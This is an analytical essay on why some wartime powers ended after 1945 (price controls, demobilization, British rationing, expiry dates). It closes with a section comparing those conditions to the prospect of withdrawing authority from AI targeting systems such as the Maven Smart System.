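Higgs's more basic objection is that wartime prices were a poorer guide than ordinary market prices to what buyers thought goods were worth, because the government set or negotiated the prices of munitions and controlled most others. Bohanon (2012), in *Economic Recovery*, gives the example of a factory that sells the government $10 million of munitions in 1944 and a million toasters for $8 million in 1947. Measured output has fallen by $2 million, although most Americans are better off. Higgs adds that anyone who dismisses the slump of 1946 as an illusion must also doubt the wartime boom, because the same accounts produced both.

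Price control also distorted the figures for goods other than meat. The official index recorded legal prices, so it understated inflation during the war and recorded the delayed rise all at once when controls ended. Officially, private-sector prices rose by 21.8 percent between 1945 and 1947. If the true rise was nearer 10 percent, as Higgs thinks, private output grew by more than 40 percent in those two years, rather than the official 34 percent.

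Samuelson anticipated this argument in The New Republic, where he predicted a campaign to "debunk" the wartime increase in production. He admitted that the figures were somewhat inflated, but insisted that the war had shown how far below its capacity the country had been working in the 1930s. Higgs replies that the fall in unemployment proves little, since the draft alone more than accounted for it.

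Samuelson has a point however output is counted, because the ships and aircraft existed and people who had been idle in 1938 built some of them. But Higgs is persuasive about 1946. People who lived through that year did not remember it as a depression, and new cars, houses and refrigerators were a better guide than total output to how well the country managed without war orders.

### Savings and postponed purchases

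Textbooks usually attribute America's prosperity after 1945 to wartime savings. In this account, Americans earned well during the war but had little to buy, then spent their savings when goods returned. One wartime estimate in the Virginia Quarterly Review put the backlog of postponed purchases, including repairs and public works, at between $35 billion and $60 billion.

Higgs found that Americans did not draw down their savings. They held $151.1 billion in cash and bank deposits in November 1945 and $168.5 billion in December 1947, and their holdings of government bonds also rose slightly. But they saved a much smaller share of each year's income. The share was 25.5 percent in 1944, had dropped to 9.5 percent two years later, and was only 4.3 percent in 1947.

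A family that earned $3,000 in 1944 and saved a quarter of it would have spent $2,250. If it saved only 5 percent of the same income in 1947, it would have spent $2,850, or $600 more, without touching its war bonds. Over the first two years of peace, consumers spent an extra $41 billion a year, and lower saving accounted for almost half of that. Most of the rest came from higher incomes, which partly reflected higher prices.

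This corrects the textbooks, but it does not make the wartime savings unimportant. A family may be more willing to stop saving if it already has two years of savings in the bank. Higgs's figures on cash are also weaker evidence than they appear, as he partly concedes, because money that one person spends ends up in someone else's account. He responds that money changed hands more slowly in 1946 than during the war, which is better evidence that people were not rushing to get rid of their cash.

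Henderson also makes a fair objection about timing. If postponed purchases had been sustaining the economy, it should have weakened once people had bought their cars and stoves, which by Samuelson's own estimate would have been in 1947. But unemployment was 3.8 percent in 1948 and rose only to 5.9 percent in the recession of 1949.

### Confidence among investors

Consumer spending alone could not have produced the recovery. Private investment rose from $10.6 billion in 1945 to $30.6 billion in 1946 and $46 billion in 1948. Higgs attributes this rise mainly to "regime certainty", meaning investors' confidence that the government would leave them their property and the income from it.

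He argues that investors had lacked this confidence since about 1935, when the more radical officials of Roosevelt's New Deal had the most influence. The war pushed many of these officials aside. Businessmen on leave from their firms ran much of the war economy, so other businessmen believed its controls were temporary. After Roosevelt's death, Truman removed more of the New Dealers. Share prices rose by about 31 percent in 1945.

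On this view, the controls were easy to lift partly because everyone had expected the government to lift them. A company that expects price ceilings to last will not build a factory to sell at those prices, and the resulting shortage becomes an argument for keeping the ceilings.

The timing fits some of Higgs's evidence better than the rest. Investment nearly tripled in 1946, when Truman was still fighting for price control and a great wave of strikes was under way. The Republican victory that Higgs emphasizes came only that November, and the law restricting unions that he also cites came in 1947. Companies that had been unable to buy civilian machinery for four years would have wanted it under almost any president.

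The crash of 1920 and 1921 is harder to explain by business confidence, because it came when the political outlook for business was good. Higgs blames the Federal Reserve for the crash. He may well be right, but then confidence was at most one of several things that had to go well.

### What Washington prepared in 1944

In 1944, while the war was still on, Congress prepared for peace by passing the GI Bill for veterans and laws on the reconversion office, ending war contracts and selling surplus property.

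Canceled war contracts could have stopped industry for months, because a manufacturer left with half-built tanks and debts to suppliers needed cash before it could make anything else. The Contract Settlement Act let agencies agree on a final payment with each contractor and lend or advance money in the meantime. Government auditors generally could not reopen a settlement later unless there was fraud. The Surplus Property Act set rules for disposing of government-owned factories and goods. Under it, Washington broke up a near-monopoly in aluminum by passing wartime plants to two newer producers, Reynolds and Kaiser.

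The laws helped firms to stop making munitions, but firms also needed civilian production to return to. Carmakers had kept their old tools, and Henderson describes how they used the dies from their 1941 cars to make the models of 1946, 1947 and part of 1948. Carmakers also had problems unrelated to their tools. The War Production Board had planned to limit General Motors to 95,096 cars in the second half of 1945, but the limit ended when the board lifted its orders. That December, Ford laid off about 40,000 people because of strikes at 14 of its suppliers.

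Sending veterans to college under the GI Bill, which historians often credit with keeping unemployment down, lowered the rate by at most 1.4 percentage points. In September 1946 the bill was paying for at most 800,000 students, and the rate would have been that much higher if all of them had been out of work. The bill also raised recorded unemployment, since it paid jobless veterans $20 a week for up to a year. The average shop job paid $28.31, so a veteran could sensibly wait for something better. About half of the unemployed men in 1946 were veterans.

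The GI Bill may have mattered more as insurance than as a way of keeping veterans out of the labor market. Discharging ten million soldiers at once is easier if none of them faces destitution in the first year. Together with the contract law and the tax rules, the bill moved much of the cost of a sudden end to mobilization from soldiers and firms to the Treasury, which could borrow enough to cover it.

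### Exports

The war had wrecked many of the factories that competed with American ones, and Europe needed almost everything. American exports were between about 4 and 6.5 percent of national output. Henderson (2012) first put them at well under 1 percent, because he had compared monthly exports with annual output, and he used that figure to reject the idea that European demand and the loss of competitors had caused the boom through exports. He acknowledged the mistake after a reader pointed it out, but still doubted that exports were enough to explain the boom.

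Taylor, Basu and McLean (2011) give a more careful estimate in *Net Exports and the Avoidance of High Unemployment During Reconversion, 1945–1947*. They put net exports, which are exports minus imports, at nearly 4 percent of output in 1946 and 1947. Tables of what each industry buys from the others make it possible to trace an exported tractor back to the workers who made its steel and mined the coal. They found that the surplus accounted for 1.33 million jobs in 1946 and 1.97 million in 1947, close to half of the growth in private employment.

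Some of the jobs that depended on exports would have survived without them, because American buyers were also short of steel and machinery in 1946 and would have taken some of what went abroad. Even if all these workers had been unemployed, the unemployment rate would have been about 6 percent in 1946 and 7 percent in 1947. That is noticeably worse than the actual rate, but only around half of what officials had forecast.

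### Britain without Lend-Lease

Britain needed American goods but had trouble paying for them. During the war it had received much of its food, fuel and equipment through Lend-Lease, the American program that supplied allies without requiring immediate payment. It had also let its exports shrink to about a third of their prewar volume so that exporters' workers could make munitions.

The arrangement constrained British reconversion even before it ended. *The Demobilisation of Industry*, a chapter of the official history of British war production published in 1952, describes how the Ministry of Aircraft Production argued against drastic cuts in late 1944 because it feared Americans would see them as "a premature conversion of our economy to civilian trade". British planners expected a long interval between the defeats of Germany and Japan, during which American supplies would continue and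 British factories would gradually return to exports, but it lasted only three months. Truman ended Lend-Lease within days of Japan's surrender, and Keynes, who was advising the British Treasury, warned ministers of a "financial Dunkirk". That December the United States agreed to lend Britain $3.75 billion.

British workers left the munitions industries about as completely as American ones did. The munitions workforce fell from a peak of 5.2 million in 1943 to below 500,000 by November 1946. *The Demobilisation of Industry* reports that people often urged the supply departments to keep making unwanted weapons to prevent unemployment, but the government never allowed it. Officials gave priority to releasing firms that could export or that made urgent civilian goods. General engineering still had a third more workers than in 1939, while textiles and clothing still had fewer than before the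 war.

Britain reconverted its factories quickly but kept its controls on what people could buy, mainly because it was short of dollars. It had fixed the pound at $4.03. Suppose that at this rate its exports earned $1 billion a year, while its people, who also had wartime savings to spend, wanted $1.8 billion of American wheat, tobacco, gasoline and films. The government could borrow the difference for a while. After that it would have to either let the pound fall, which would make every import more expensive, or decide which imports to allow. If it limited meat imports and kept the price low, it would also have to ration meat, or the first people in the queue would get it all.

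Britain soon had to lift one of these controls, because its loan agreement with the United States required it to let foreigners exchange the pounds they earned in current trade for dollars. Britain began doing so on 15 July 1947. Holders of pounds converted them so fast that the government suspended the arrangement on 20 August, with most of the loan gone. Lifting exchange control had nearly left Britain unable to buy food abroad, a more serious consequence than the higher meat prices Americans paid after Truman's price controls lapsed in 1946.

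### New purposes for old powers

The British government's emergency powers rested on laws that Parliament had passed in 1939 and 1940 to fight the war. Ministers openly asked to keep using them for other things. One told the Lords in October 1945 that the old powers were "beginning to wear rather thin" and that the government needed authority to use them "for economic purposes" (Hansard, 1945). The resulting Supplies and Services (Transitional Powers) Act let the government use wartime regulations to deal with shortages and reconstruction.

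The idea was older than the Labour government that passed the Act. Herbert Morrison had introduced a similar bill for Churchill's coalition in May 1945, but the Conservative caretaker government that followed dropped it. How long the powers should last was more contentious, and the opposition forced two votes on that clause in October. The Act became law on 10 December 1945 for a term of five years, as Morrison reminded the Commons when he asked for an extension (Hansard, 1950).

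By 1947, according to Hansard, a minister told Parliament that "we are not at war; but we are facing grave economic difficulties". American officials also used war powers for peacetime ends, as the Supreme Court accepted in the rent case, but they had to argue that the war was still causing the problem. Parliament instead changed the purpose of the British controls, which made them easier to keep but also meant that members had debated what they were keeping.

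Britain began rationing bread in July 1946, something it had never done during the war. Harvests abroad had been poor, and the government wanted to save dollars and also had to feed the British zone of occupied Germany. An ordinary adult could have nine ounces a day. Rationing bread was deeply unpopular and probably saved little wheat.

| Rationed item | Rationing began | Rationing ended |
|---|---|---|
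| Bread | July 1946 | July 1948 |
| Clothes | June 1941 | March 1949 |
| Gasoline | September 1939 | May 1950 |
| Sweets | July 1942 | April 1949, restored that August, ended February 1953 |
| Sugar | January 1940 | September 1953 |
| Meat | March 1940 | July 1954 |

Harold Wilson, the Labour minister in charge of trade, announced a "bonfire of controls" on 5 November 1948, when the British light bonfires to mark a failed plot against Parliament. It ended the need for about 200,000 licenses and permits a year, and the government removed more controls in 1949. Sweet rationing shows why the government moved carefully. It ended in April 1949, but shops could not keep up with demand, and by August sweets were rationed again.

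### Scarcity or a taste for planning?

Critics of the Labour government have long argued that it kept controls because it liked them. It had won the 1945 election promising to plan the economy, and many of its supporters thought rationing was fairer than letting the rich outbid the poor. In October 1950 it announced that it would seek permanent powers over production and prices, but it never passed a law to create them.

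The Conservatives returned to office in October 1951 after campaigning to "set the people free". They soon cut imports because Britain was again running short of foreign currency, and they rationed meat for almost three more years. Earlier, a coalition under a Conservative prime minister had drafted the first version of the 1945 Act, and Labour had carried out the "bonfire of controls". If ideology had been the main reason for the controls, the change of government should have made more difference than it did.

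West Germany is the best objection to the argument that Britain kept its controls because goods were scarce. It was poorer than Britain, yet it dropped most of its price controls in June 1948, after which its shops filled and its economy grew fast. Henderson sees this as a repeat of the American experience under harsher conditions. But a currency reform at the same time wiped out more than nine-tenths of the money Germans held, so few had savings left to bid up prices. A British government could have copied this only by destroying the savings it had urged its citizens to build up for the war effort.

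Scarcity was also partly a result of policy. Britain kept the pound at $4.03 until September 1949, when it devalued to $2.80, and it kept large forces abroad, which cost foreign currency. The government could have lifted some controls earlier if it had devalued sooner or given up overseas commitments. Labour's preference for planning probably explains some of the delay in ending licenses and building permits, but less of the delay in ending food controls.

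Scarcity also explains rent control, the main American exception, because builders could not put up houses quickly enough. For other goods, Americans could lift a control and expect supply to rise within months, because the country had factories, raw materials and customers at home and did not need foreign currency.

Ending controls still hurt American workers. According to Phenomenal World, their real incomes fell by 8 percent between the first half of 1946 and the first half of 1947, while profits took a larger share of national income. That was a heavy loss for people who had expected peace to make them better off, but it did not threaten the food supply or bring back the unemployment of the 1930s. In Britain in 1946, ending import controls would have put at risk both the currency and the wheat it paid for. By 1954 British exports had recovered and food was more plentiful, so the country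 could end meat rationing with little disruption.

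## Which political and strategic conditions made the reversal possible?

A government may prefer to keep a power that it could safely give up. The United States could have stopped reading private telegrams in 1945 without harming the economy, but it continued for thirty years. Prosperity helps to explain why price control could end when it did, but not why some wartime powers ended while others survived in the same country.

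Seven political and strategic conditions might explain the difference:

- the war had a clear end, and Allied troops occupied the defeated countries
- many of the new powers had expiry dates
- voters felt the costs of the wartime system every day
- organized groups, above all soldiers' families and business, stood to gain from ending it
- many of the people running it were temporary and had careers to return to
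- the prewar institutions were still standing
- only the United States had the atomic bomb, which made a small army look safe

Victory and the atomic monopoly affected the whole country, so only comparison with other wars can help show whether they made the reversal possible. The other conditions varied between agencies, which allows some comparison within 1945.

### A clear end to the war

By September 1945 Germany and Japan had surrendered, and Allied troops were in both countries. No general could argue that the Army needed eight million people in case the enemy attacked again. Officials who wanted to keep a wartime power had to find another reason for it, such as inflation or the housing shortage.

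In law the war took more than six years longer to end.

| Date | What happened | Effect on wartime powers |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | The fighting stopped | Agencies could revoke their own orders |
| 31 December 1946 | Truman proclaimed the end of "hostilities" | About 20 statutes ended at once and 33 later, mostly after six months |
| 25 July 1947 | Truman signed a joint resolution of Congress | Some 175 provisions affected, within a year at most |
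| 19 October 1951 | The state of war with Germany ended | Little, because the war with Japan legally continued |
| 28 April 1952 | The state of war with Japan and the emergencies of 1939 and 1941 ended | Most remaining powers lost their legal basis, apart from those Congress had just extended |

At a press conference on the last day of 1946, a reporter asked Truman whether the proclamation formally ended the war (Truman Library, 1946). Truman said he thought it did, but then said Congress would have to end both the state of war and the emergencies. Yet he ended those emergencies himself in 1952 with *Proclamation 2974*. Even the president seems to have been unsure who could end them. *Time* counted nearly 500 emergency measures still in force after the 1946 announcement, from a rule on butter substitutes at a Washington hospital to the death sentence for deserters.

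In 1948 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order to remove a German as an enemy alien, because a "declared war" with Germany still existed three years after the fighting ended. In April 1952, as peace with Japan approached, Congress kept a list of war powers in force until 1 June, regardless of any proclamation of peace. The surrenders themselves ended very few powers, but they mattered because they changed what voters and officials would accept.

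### Powers with expiry dates

Most of the powers in the First and Second War Powers Acts could end in three ways. They could lapse on the date in the law, the president could end them sooner, or both houses of Congress could do so by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot overrule the executive by a vote that bypasses the president, so taking back a delegated power early now generally requires a bill that the president can veto.

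The weak point of the 1941 Act was that its time limit ran from "the termination of the war", which the U.S. Congress did not define. If that meant the peace with Japan, the president's power to reorganize agencies could have lasted until October 1952. The Evening Star's *End of 'hostilities'* (1947), a New Year's Day editorial, complained that Congress had followed no set pattern in limiting its wartime statutes. The statutes therefore had to be reviewed one by one. According to Truman's statement at the Truman Library (1947), the July resolution came out of joint studies by the Attorney General and the judiciary committees of both houses.

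The 1942 Act set a calendar date for its expiry, which left less to argue about. It also set a deadline for smaller measures, such as a wartime five-cent coin that could be produced only until the end of 1946. But Congress kept changing the Act's main date, and a skeptic could say that an expiry date only determines when the powers will be renewed.

The content of the renewals answers the skeptic fairly well. U.S. Code's *War and National Defense, Appendix* reprints the First Decontrol Act of March 1947, in which Congress declared it "vital to a free economy" to remove the emergency controls except in limited cases. The government could go on allocating only a short list of things for another three months, including cinchona bark (the source of quinine), rope fibers, tin, antimony, the new antibiotic streptomycin, tractors for export and space on the railroads. The Act also barred officials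 from allocating any material that they were not already allocating on 24 March, so they could not revive a lapsed control. Each renewal made Congress decide which powers to keep, and in 1947 it kept very few.

### Costs that voters felt, and groups that wanted the end

In 1945 almost every American family knew someone waiting for a ship home, and in 1946 most had trouble buying meat. Congressmen heard about both problems constantly but heard nothing about the telegrams.

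It is less clear whether organized groups made much difference. Sharp concludes that, despite the fathers' clubs, most of the pressure to bring the soldiers home was unorganized. Congressmen knew it was genuine, which made it hard to resist. Business was divided over decontrol, and the ranchers who broke meat control did not need an organization. In these cases, many people felt the same burden at the same time. Organization may matter more when few people feel such a burden, as it did for the atomic scientists who opposed Army control.

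Voters will accept hardship if they think the reason for it still holds. The British put up with food rationing for nine years after the war, and Americans accepted a new draft in 1948.

People who feel the burden of a policy must also be able to influence a decision about it. *Senate rejects resolution to halt the Iran war* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the Senate narrowly rejected the resolution in September 2026, while gasoline prices were upsetting the midterm campaign. The vote concerned a war still under way, so it is poor evidence on demobilization. But it shows how much procedure matters, because opponents of the Iran war had to win a vote, while opponents of price control in 1946 did not.

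### Temporary staff

The war agencies borrowed many of their senior people. A law of June 1940 let the government employ "dollar-a-year men", executives who worked for a token salary while their firms usually kept paying them. That permission lasted only until the president declared the emergency over, and the law is on the repeal list that Truman sent Congress in February 1947, held by the Truman Library. The list also mentions temporary Army officers, whose commissions ran for the emergency plus six months and whom the president could dismiss at any time.

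People on such terms lost little when their office closed, and some were desperate to leave. *Redeployment and Demobilization* recounts that in 1919 the soldiers who processed other soldiers' discharges complained so bitterly about having to stay that the Army replaced them with civilians.

Still, not every official with another career wanted to give up wartime powers. Chester Bowles could have returned to advertising, where he had made his name, yet he fought harder than almost anyone to keep the Office of Price Administration (OPA) running. Temporary staffing probably made closures easier in a more modest way, because once Congress had decided to close an office, few people inside it had their whole careers at stake. By contrast, the Army's signals intelligence agency had existed before the war and expected to continue after it, and it asked the cable companies to keep handing over their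 traffic.

### Somebody to take the powers back

Power can be returned to its previous holders only if they still exist, and Congress had taken care to preserve them. Under the First War Powers Act, a president who thought a bureau should be abolished had to report to Congress and recommend it. The Act also suspended conflicting laws without repealing them. Elections went ahead on schedule in 1942 and 1944.

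The same was true of much of the economy. The Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion's *The Road to Tokyo and Beyond*, a July 1945 report to the president, noted that the government bought clothes, transport and construction equipment in war and peace alike. Many of its suppliers had therefore "kept in practice in their peacetime art". The report estimated that physical reconversion would leave 44.6 million jobs untouched. A purchasing manager who could no longer rely on a government allocation of copper in late 1945 had bought copper on the open market only four or five years earlier, and the supplier had sold it there.

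Officials had also expected from the beginning to return to peacetime arrangements. In November 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the war, Roosevelt asked a planning board to start work on plans for the "post defense" period.

The best objection is that people will not go back to an institution they no longer trust. In 1947, officials could have returned to the old separation between the Army and the Navy, but they built something new. According to the U.S. Army Office of the Chief of Military History, they believed that the war had proved the need for unified control and that long-range aircraft had ended the protection the oceans used to give. The atomic program had no earlier institution to return to, since nobody had made atomic bombs before the war.

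### The atomic monopoly

The argument for the bomb as a cause is that a country able to destroy Soviet cities did not need millions of soldiers, because the Soviet Union would not dare to attack it. American strategy from 1947 relied on similar reasoning. The same Army history describes a judgment that the atomic monopoly would lead the Soviet Union to avoid direct aggression and exploit civil strife in war-damaged countries. The United States therefore put economic aid first.

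The larger the Soviet army was, the more reassuring the bomb had to be. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Schnabel 1996), an official history, describes Western armies disbanding "in haste and disarray" while the Soviet Union stayed almost at wartime strength. Figures that Nikita Khrushchev released in 1960 show Soviet forces falling from about 11.4 million people in 1945 to 2.9 million in 1948, which supports Sharp's view that the Soviet Union also demobilized rapidly. But American leaders' beliefs at the time matter more here. If the Joint Chiefs thought they faced an undiminished Soviet army and the government kept cutting anyway, something must have made the cuts look tolerable, and the bomb is the obvious candidate.

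The atomic bomb explains the low ceilings of 1947 to 1950 better than it explains the rush to bring soldiers home. The War Department published the rules for its point system in August 1944, almost a year before the first atomic test, and the soldiers who marched in Manila were not thinking about deterrence. The arsenal was also tiny, with about nine weapons in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later, and very few people knew the number. Schnabel writes that few Americans realized the Cold War had begun until it was well under way, which is a simpler explanation for public calm than the bomb.

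### What happened after other wars

The American army of 1918 is the best evidence that rapid demobilization did not require the atomic bomb. Within an hour of hearing that Germany had signed the armistice, the War Department was discharging men, and it turned back trains full of new draftees. By the end of November 1919 the Army had released 3.4 million people, and in June 1920 it had 209,901 left, roughly one-eighteenth of its wartime strength. The army of 1945 took slightly longer to shrink to one-eighth of its wartime strength. The Union army had demobilized nearly as fast in 1865, releasing about 900,000 of its million soldiers by the end of the year.

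The victory of 1918 was not as clear as that of 1945. Most of Germany was unoccupied, and EBSCO's *Demobilization of U.S. Forces After World War I* describes how the Americans kept an army on the Rhine, ready to fight if the peace talks failed. The United States did not formally end the war for almost three years. But families wanted their sons back, the war was costing $50 million a day, and hardly anyone in America expected another attack.

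After the Korean War, by contrast, American defense spending stayed high. The armistice of July 1953 left the North Korean government in power, with the Soviet Union and China still behind it. Defense spending rose from about $14 billion in the fiscal year that ended just after the war began to a peak of about $53 billion in 1953, and it did not fall below $42 billion for the rest of the decade. The United States had lost its atomic monopoly in 1949 but had a growing lead in nuclear weapons, and President Eisenhower cited that lead to justify cutting the Army from about 1.5 million people to under 900,000 by 1960. Nuclear weapons could replace soldiers even without a monopoly, but they could not bring the budget back to its old level while the Soviet Union remained a rival.

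The authorization to use force that Congress passed in September 2001, after the attacks on New York and Washington, has no expiry date. It was aimed at the organizations responsible and those who had helped them, and such organizations cannot surrender as a state can. The law outlasted the withdrawal of American troops from Afghanistan in August 2021 and was still in force at the end of September 2026, when Dixon (2026) argued in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* that successive administrations had stretched it beyond any reasonable interpretation to fight a worldwide war. KSL's *Sen. Mike Lee spearheads effort to repeal the country's oldest military authorization* describes an older authorization, for the Middle East, that has outlived the Cold War by decades.

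Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, calls the 2001 law "not terribly important today". If presidents can use force without relying on it, an expiry date would have achieved less than Dixon hopes. Molly Nixon (2026), in *25 Years of the Post–9/11 War Powers Presidency*, wants Congress to reclaim its constitutional power, starting by replacing the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law meant to limit what presidents can do without congressional approval.

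Americans mostly believed the danger was over after 1918 and 1945, but not after 1953 and 2001. This belief seems to have mattered more than occupying the enemy or having an atomic monopoly, although both probably strengthened it in 1945.

### Six cases from 1945

The table compares six parts of the American war effort on the conditions that differed between them.

| Case | Did most voters feel a cost? | Who wanted it to end? | Expiry date? | Mostly temporary staff? | Prewar arrangement to return to? | Outcome |
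|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime army | Yes | Soldiers, families | Yes, in the draft law | Yes | Yes | Fell to an eighth of its size |
| War Production Board (WPB) controls | Partly | Its own heads, some firms | Yes | At the top | Yes | Mostly ended in August 1945 |
| OPA price ceilings | Yes | Ranchers, manufacturers, by late 1946 many shoppers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly all ended in 1946, but not rent control |
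| Office of Strategic Services | No | Rival departments, some newspapers | No | Mostly | Partly | Closed in 1945, much of the work passed to the CIA |
| Atomic program | No | Scientists, who opposed only Army control | No | Partly | No | Continued under civilians |
| Secret reading of cables | No | Nobody who knew, except perhaps the companies' lawyers | No | No | Yes | Continued until 1975 |

Two columns separate the cases. The army, the WPB's controls and the price ceilings all imposed burdens that people felt, at least in part, and all had expiry dates. They ended or shrank drastically. The other three imposed no such burdens and had no expiry dates, and their work continued. Having temporary staff does not separate the cases, since the Office of Strategic Services had plenty. Nor does having a prewar arrangement to return to, because Americans had sent telegrams before the war without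 the Army reading them.

Felt costs and expiry dates go together in every row of the table, so it cannot show which of them led to the reversal. The two may be linked, since legislators had most reason to put an expiry date in a law that their constituents would notice. Two cases outside the table help a little to separate them. Workers paid the wartime income tax, but it had no general expiry date, and it stayed in place after the war. Truman ended the legal censorship of cables years before its limit, "during the present war", required it.

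Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and there are only six rows, so many explanations will fit. The answers also depend on judgment. Someone who counts the Office of Strategic Services as a power that ended, which is reasonable because the agency closed, will find that a wartime power can end without a felt cost or an expiry date. Several causes also acted on each case at once. The price ceilings faced a meat shortage, a hostile election and an expiry date within a few months, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

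The most serious problem with these conditions is that the people who proposed them already knew what had happened. Anyone who knows that the Army read cables in secret for thirty years will put visibility on the list. A fairer test would apply the list to a country whose history was not used to draw it up, such as Britain, where it fits poorly. Rationing was visible to British voters at every meal and the government's emergency powers had a time limit, yet rationing lasted until 1954.

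## Would the same conditions hold for AI command systems?

The Maven Smart System is the closest thing the United States has to an AI command system in wartime use. Palantir builds it, American forces have used it heavily in the war with Iran, and the Pentagon keeps extending it to more units and kinds of work. People still order the strikes, so Maven does not yet have the kind of authority that the argument from 1945 concerns. But an army under pressure would probably give it that authority. Enough is public about Maven's users, contracts and rules to compare it with the agencies of the 1940s.

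### Maven in late 2026

About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026, and more than 100,000 did by September. At a conference reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, linked the growth to the war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven at the same conference with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day.

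Stanley also says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, all the combatant commands (the headquarters that run American military operations) now use it, and the Pentagon is adding data on logistics, readiness and budgets. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the Marine Corps extended access to authorized people at every level on 1 October. NATO's own version became fully operational on 22 June, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

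CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, describes how its users plan a strike.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Building the picture | Puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other data on one map | Moves between the sources |
| Finding targets | Marks possible targets with a yellow box | Checks the label |
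| Choosing a weapon | Proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons by time, distance and fuel | Selects one |
| Striking | Carries the order | Gives the order |
| Checking the result | Shows live surveillance | Judges the effect |

People approve every important step, but they no longer put the information together. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven with a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had drawn on more than 2,000.

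Suppose a cell of 20 people working 12-hour shifts handled 340 targets in a day. Each target would get about 42 minutes of one person's time for everything from checking the image to choosing the aircraft, compared with about 70 hours in a cell of 2,000. Forty-two minutes is long enough to catch many mistakes, but the 20 people would be approving a picture of the battlefield that they had not assembled and would not have had time to assemble.

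The speed matters to commanders at every level. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in May that AI had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours, and that Maven's users ranged from operators in the field to the president.

### American rules on human control

The main rule is Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's order on autonomy in weapons, last revised in 2023. According to ARI, an American AI policy group, the directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. Because a person selects from the targets Maven proposes, Maven does not count as autonomous, however heavily its users rely on the proposals.

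The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it has never clearly defined them. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define them in its draft of the annual defense bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the main requirements: people would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, a fail-safe would have to let them take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill.

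Senior Democrats wrote most of this text and the Republican majority accepted it, so the idea of human control has support in both parties. Both parties also support the spread of the technology, and the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it. The draft assigns testing of the systems to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

ARI would go further and require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defenses that have to react at once. The figure comes from research suggesting that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation. In five seconds an operator might notice that something was badly wrong, but could not check whether a target was legitimate.

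In June, however, the president told the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A stop button and a manual mode would make it technically possible to withdraw an AI system's authority. But none of the provisions that the Arms Control Association and ARI describe would set a date for that authority to end after a war, or require a headquarters to show that it could still work without the system.

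### The conditions of 1945, one by one

Some wartime powers ended after 1945 under particular political and strategic conditions. The table compares six of those conditions with the ones a government would face if it had given AI systems command roles during a war.

| Condition | After 1945 | After a war with AI command systems |
|---|---|---|
| A clear end | Germany and Japan surrendered | Unlikely against a nuclear-armed enemy |
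| Expiry dates | In most of the new laws | None so far, apart from contracts and yearly budgets |
| Costs that voters felt | Absent sons, empty butchers' shops | Small for most voters |
| A group that gained from the end | Soldiers, families, many firms | No large one |
| An older way of working | Four or five years old | Available now, but fading |
| A rival that had also disarmed | Enemies occupied, Soviet forces cut by three-quarters | Very hard to check |

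The end of a war would not remove the reason for Project Maven, because it was not created for one war. Its first task was to analyze surveillance video, and surveillance continues in peacetime. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered Maven to become a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the budget. He promised "stable funding" in his memo, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) quotes. The Pentagon asked for more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven in fiscal year 2027. Maven's managers already have a reason to keep it after a war, which is to be ready for the next one, whereas officials in 1945 needed a new reason to keep a wartime power.

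In a larger war, an army might go further and let the software order strikes without approval. A clear end to the war would make that permission easier to withdraw, because commanders could no longer say that lives immediately depended on it. But the countries most likely to push the United States into such a step have nuclear weapons, and American troops could not occupy them as they occupied Germany and Japan. A war with one of them would more likely end as the Korean War did, with an armistice and both sides still armed.

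The closest equivalents to an expiry date are Maven's contract, which runs through 2029 with a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion, and the yearly vote on defense spending. Both are weaker than the date in the price control law. Congress funds Maven as one item in a much larger bill, so its opponents would need a majority to remove it.

Price control stopped in 1946 when Congress and Truman failed to agree on a price law, but if Congress fails to agree on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth can still build as much of it as existing law allows. He announced this permanent headquarters for drones and other autonomous systems in September. Setting up a full combatant command requires a law, but *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November under which Hegseth "can delegate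 available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

The same memo set a deadline of 4 December for directing the services on career fields in robotics. Officers who make their careers in the new command will lose more if it closes than the executives borrowed by the War Production Board lost when it closed.

Congress could still put an expiry date in any future law that lets AI systems attack without approval. The Second War Powers Act, which set a calendar date for its own expiry, is a reasonable model.

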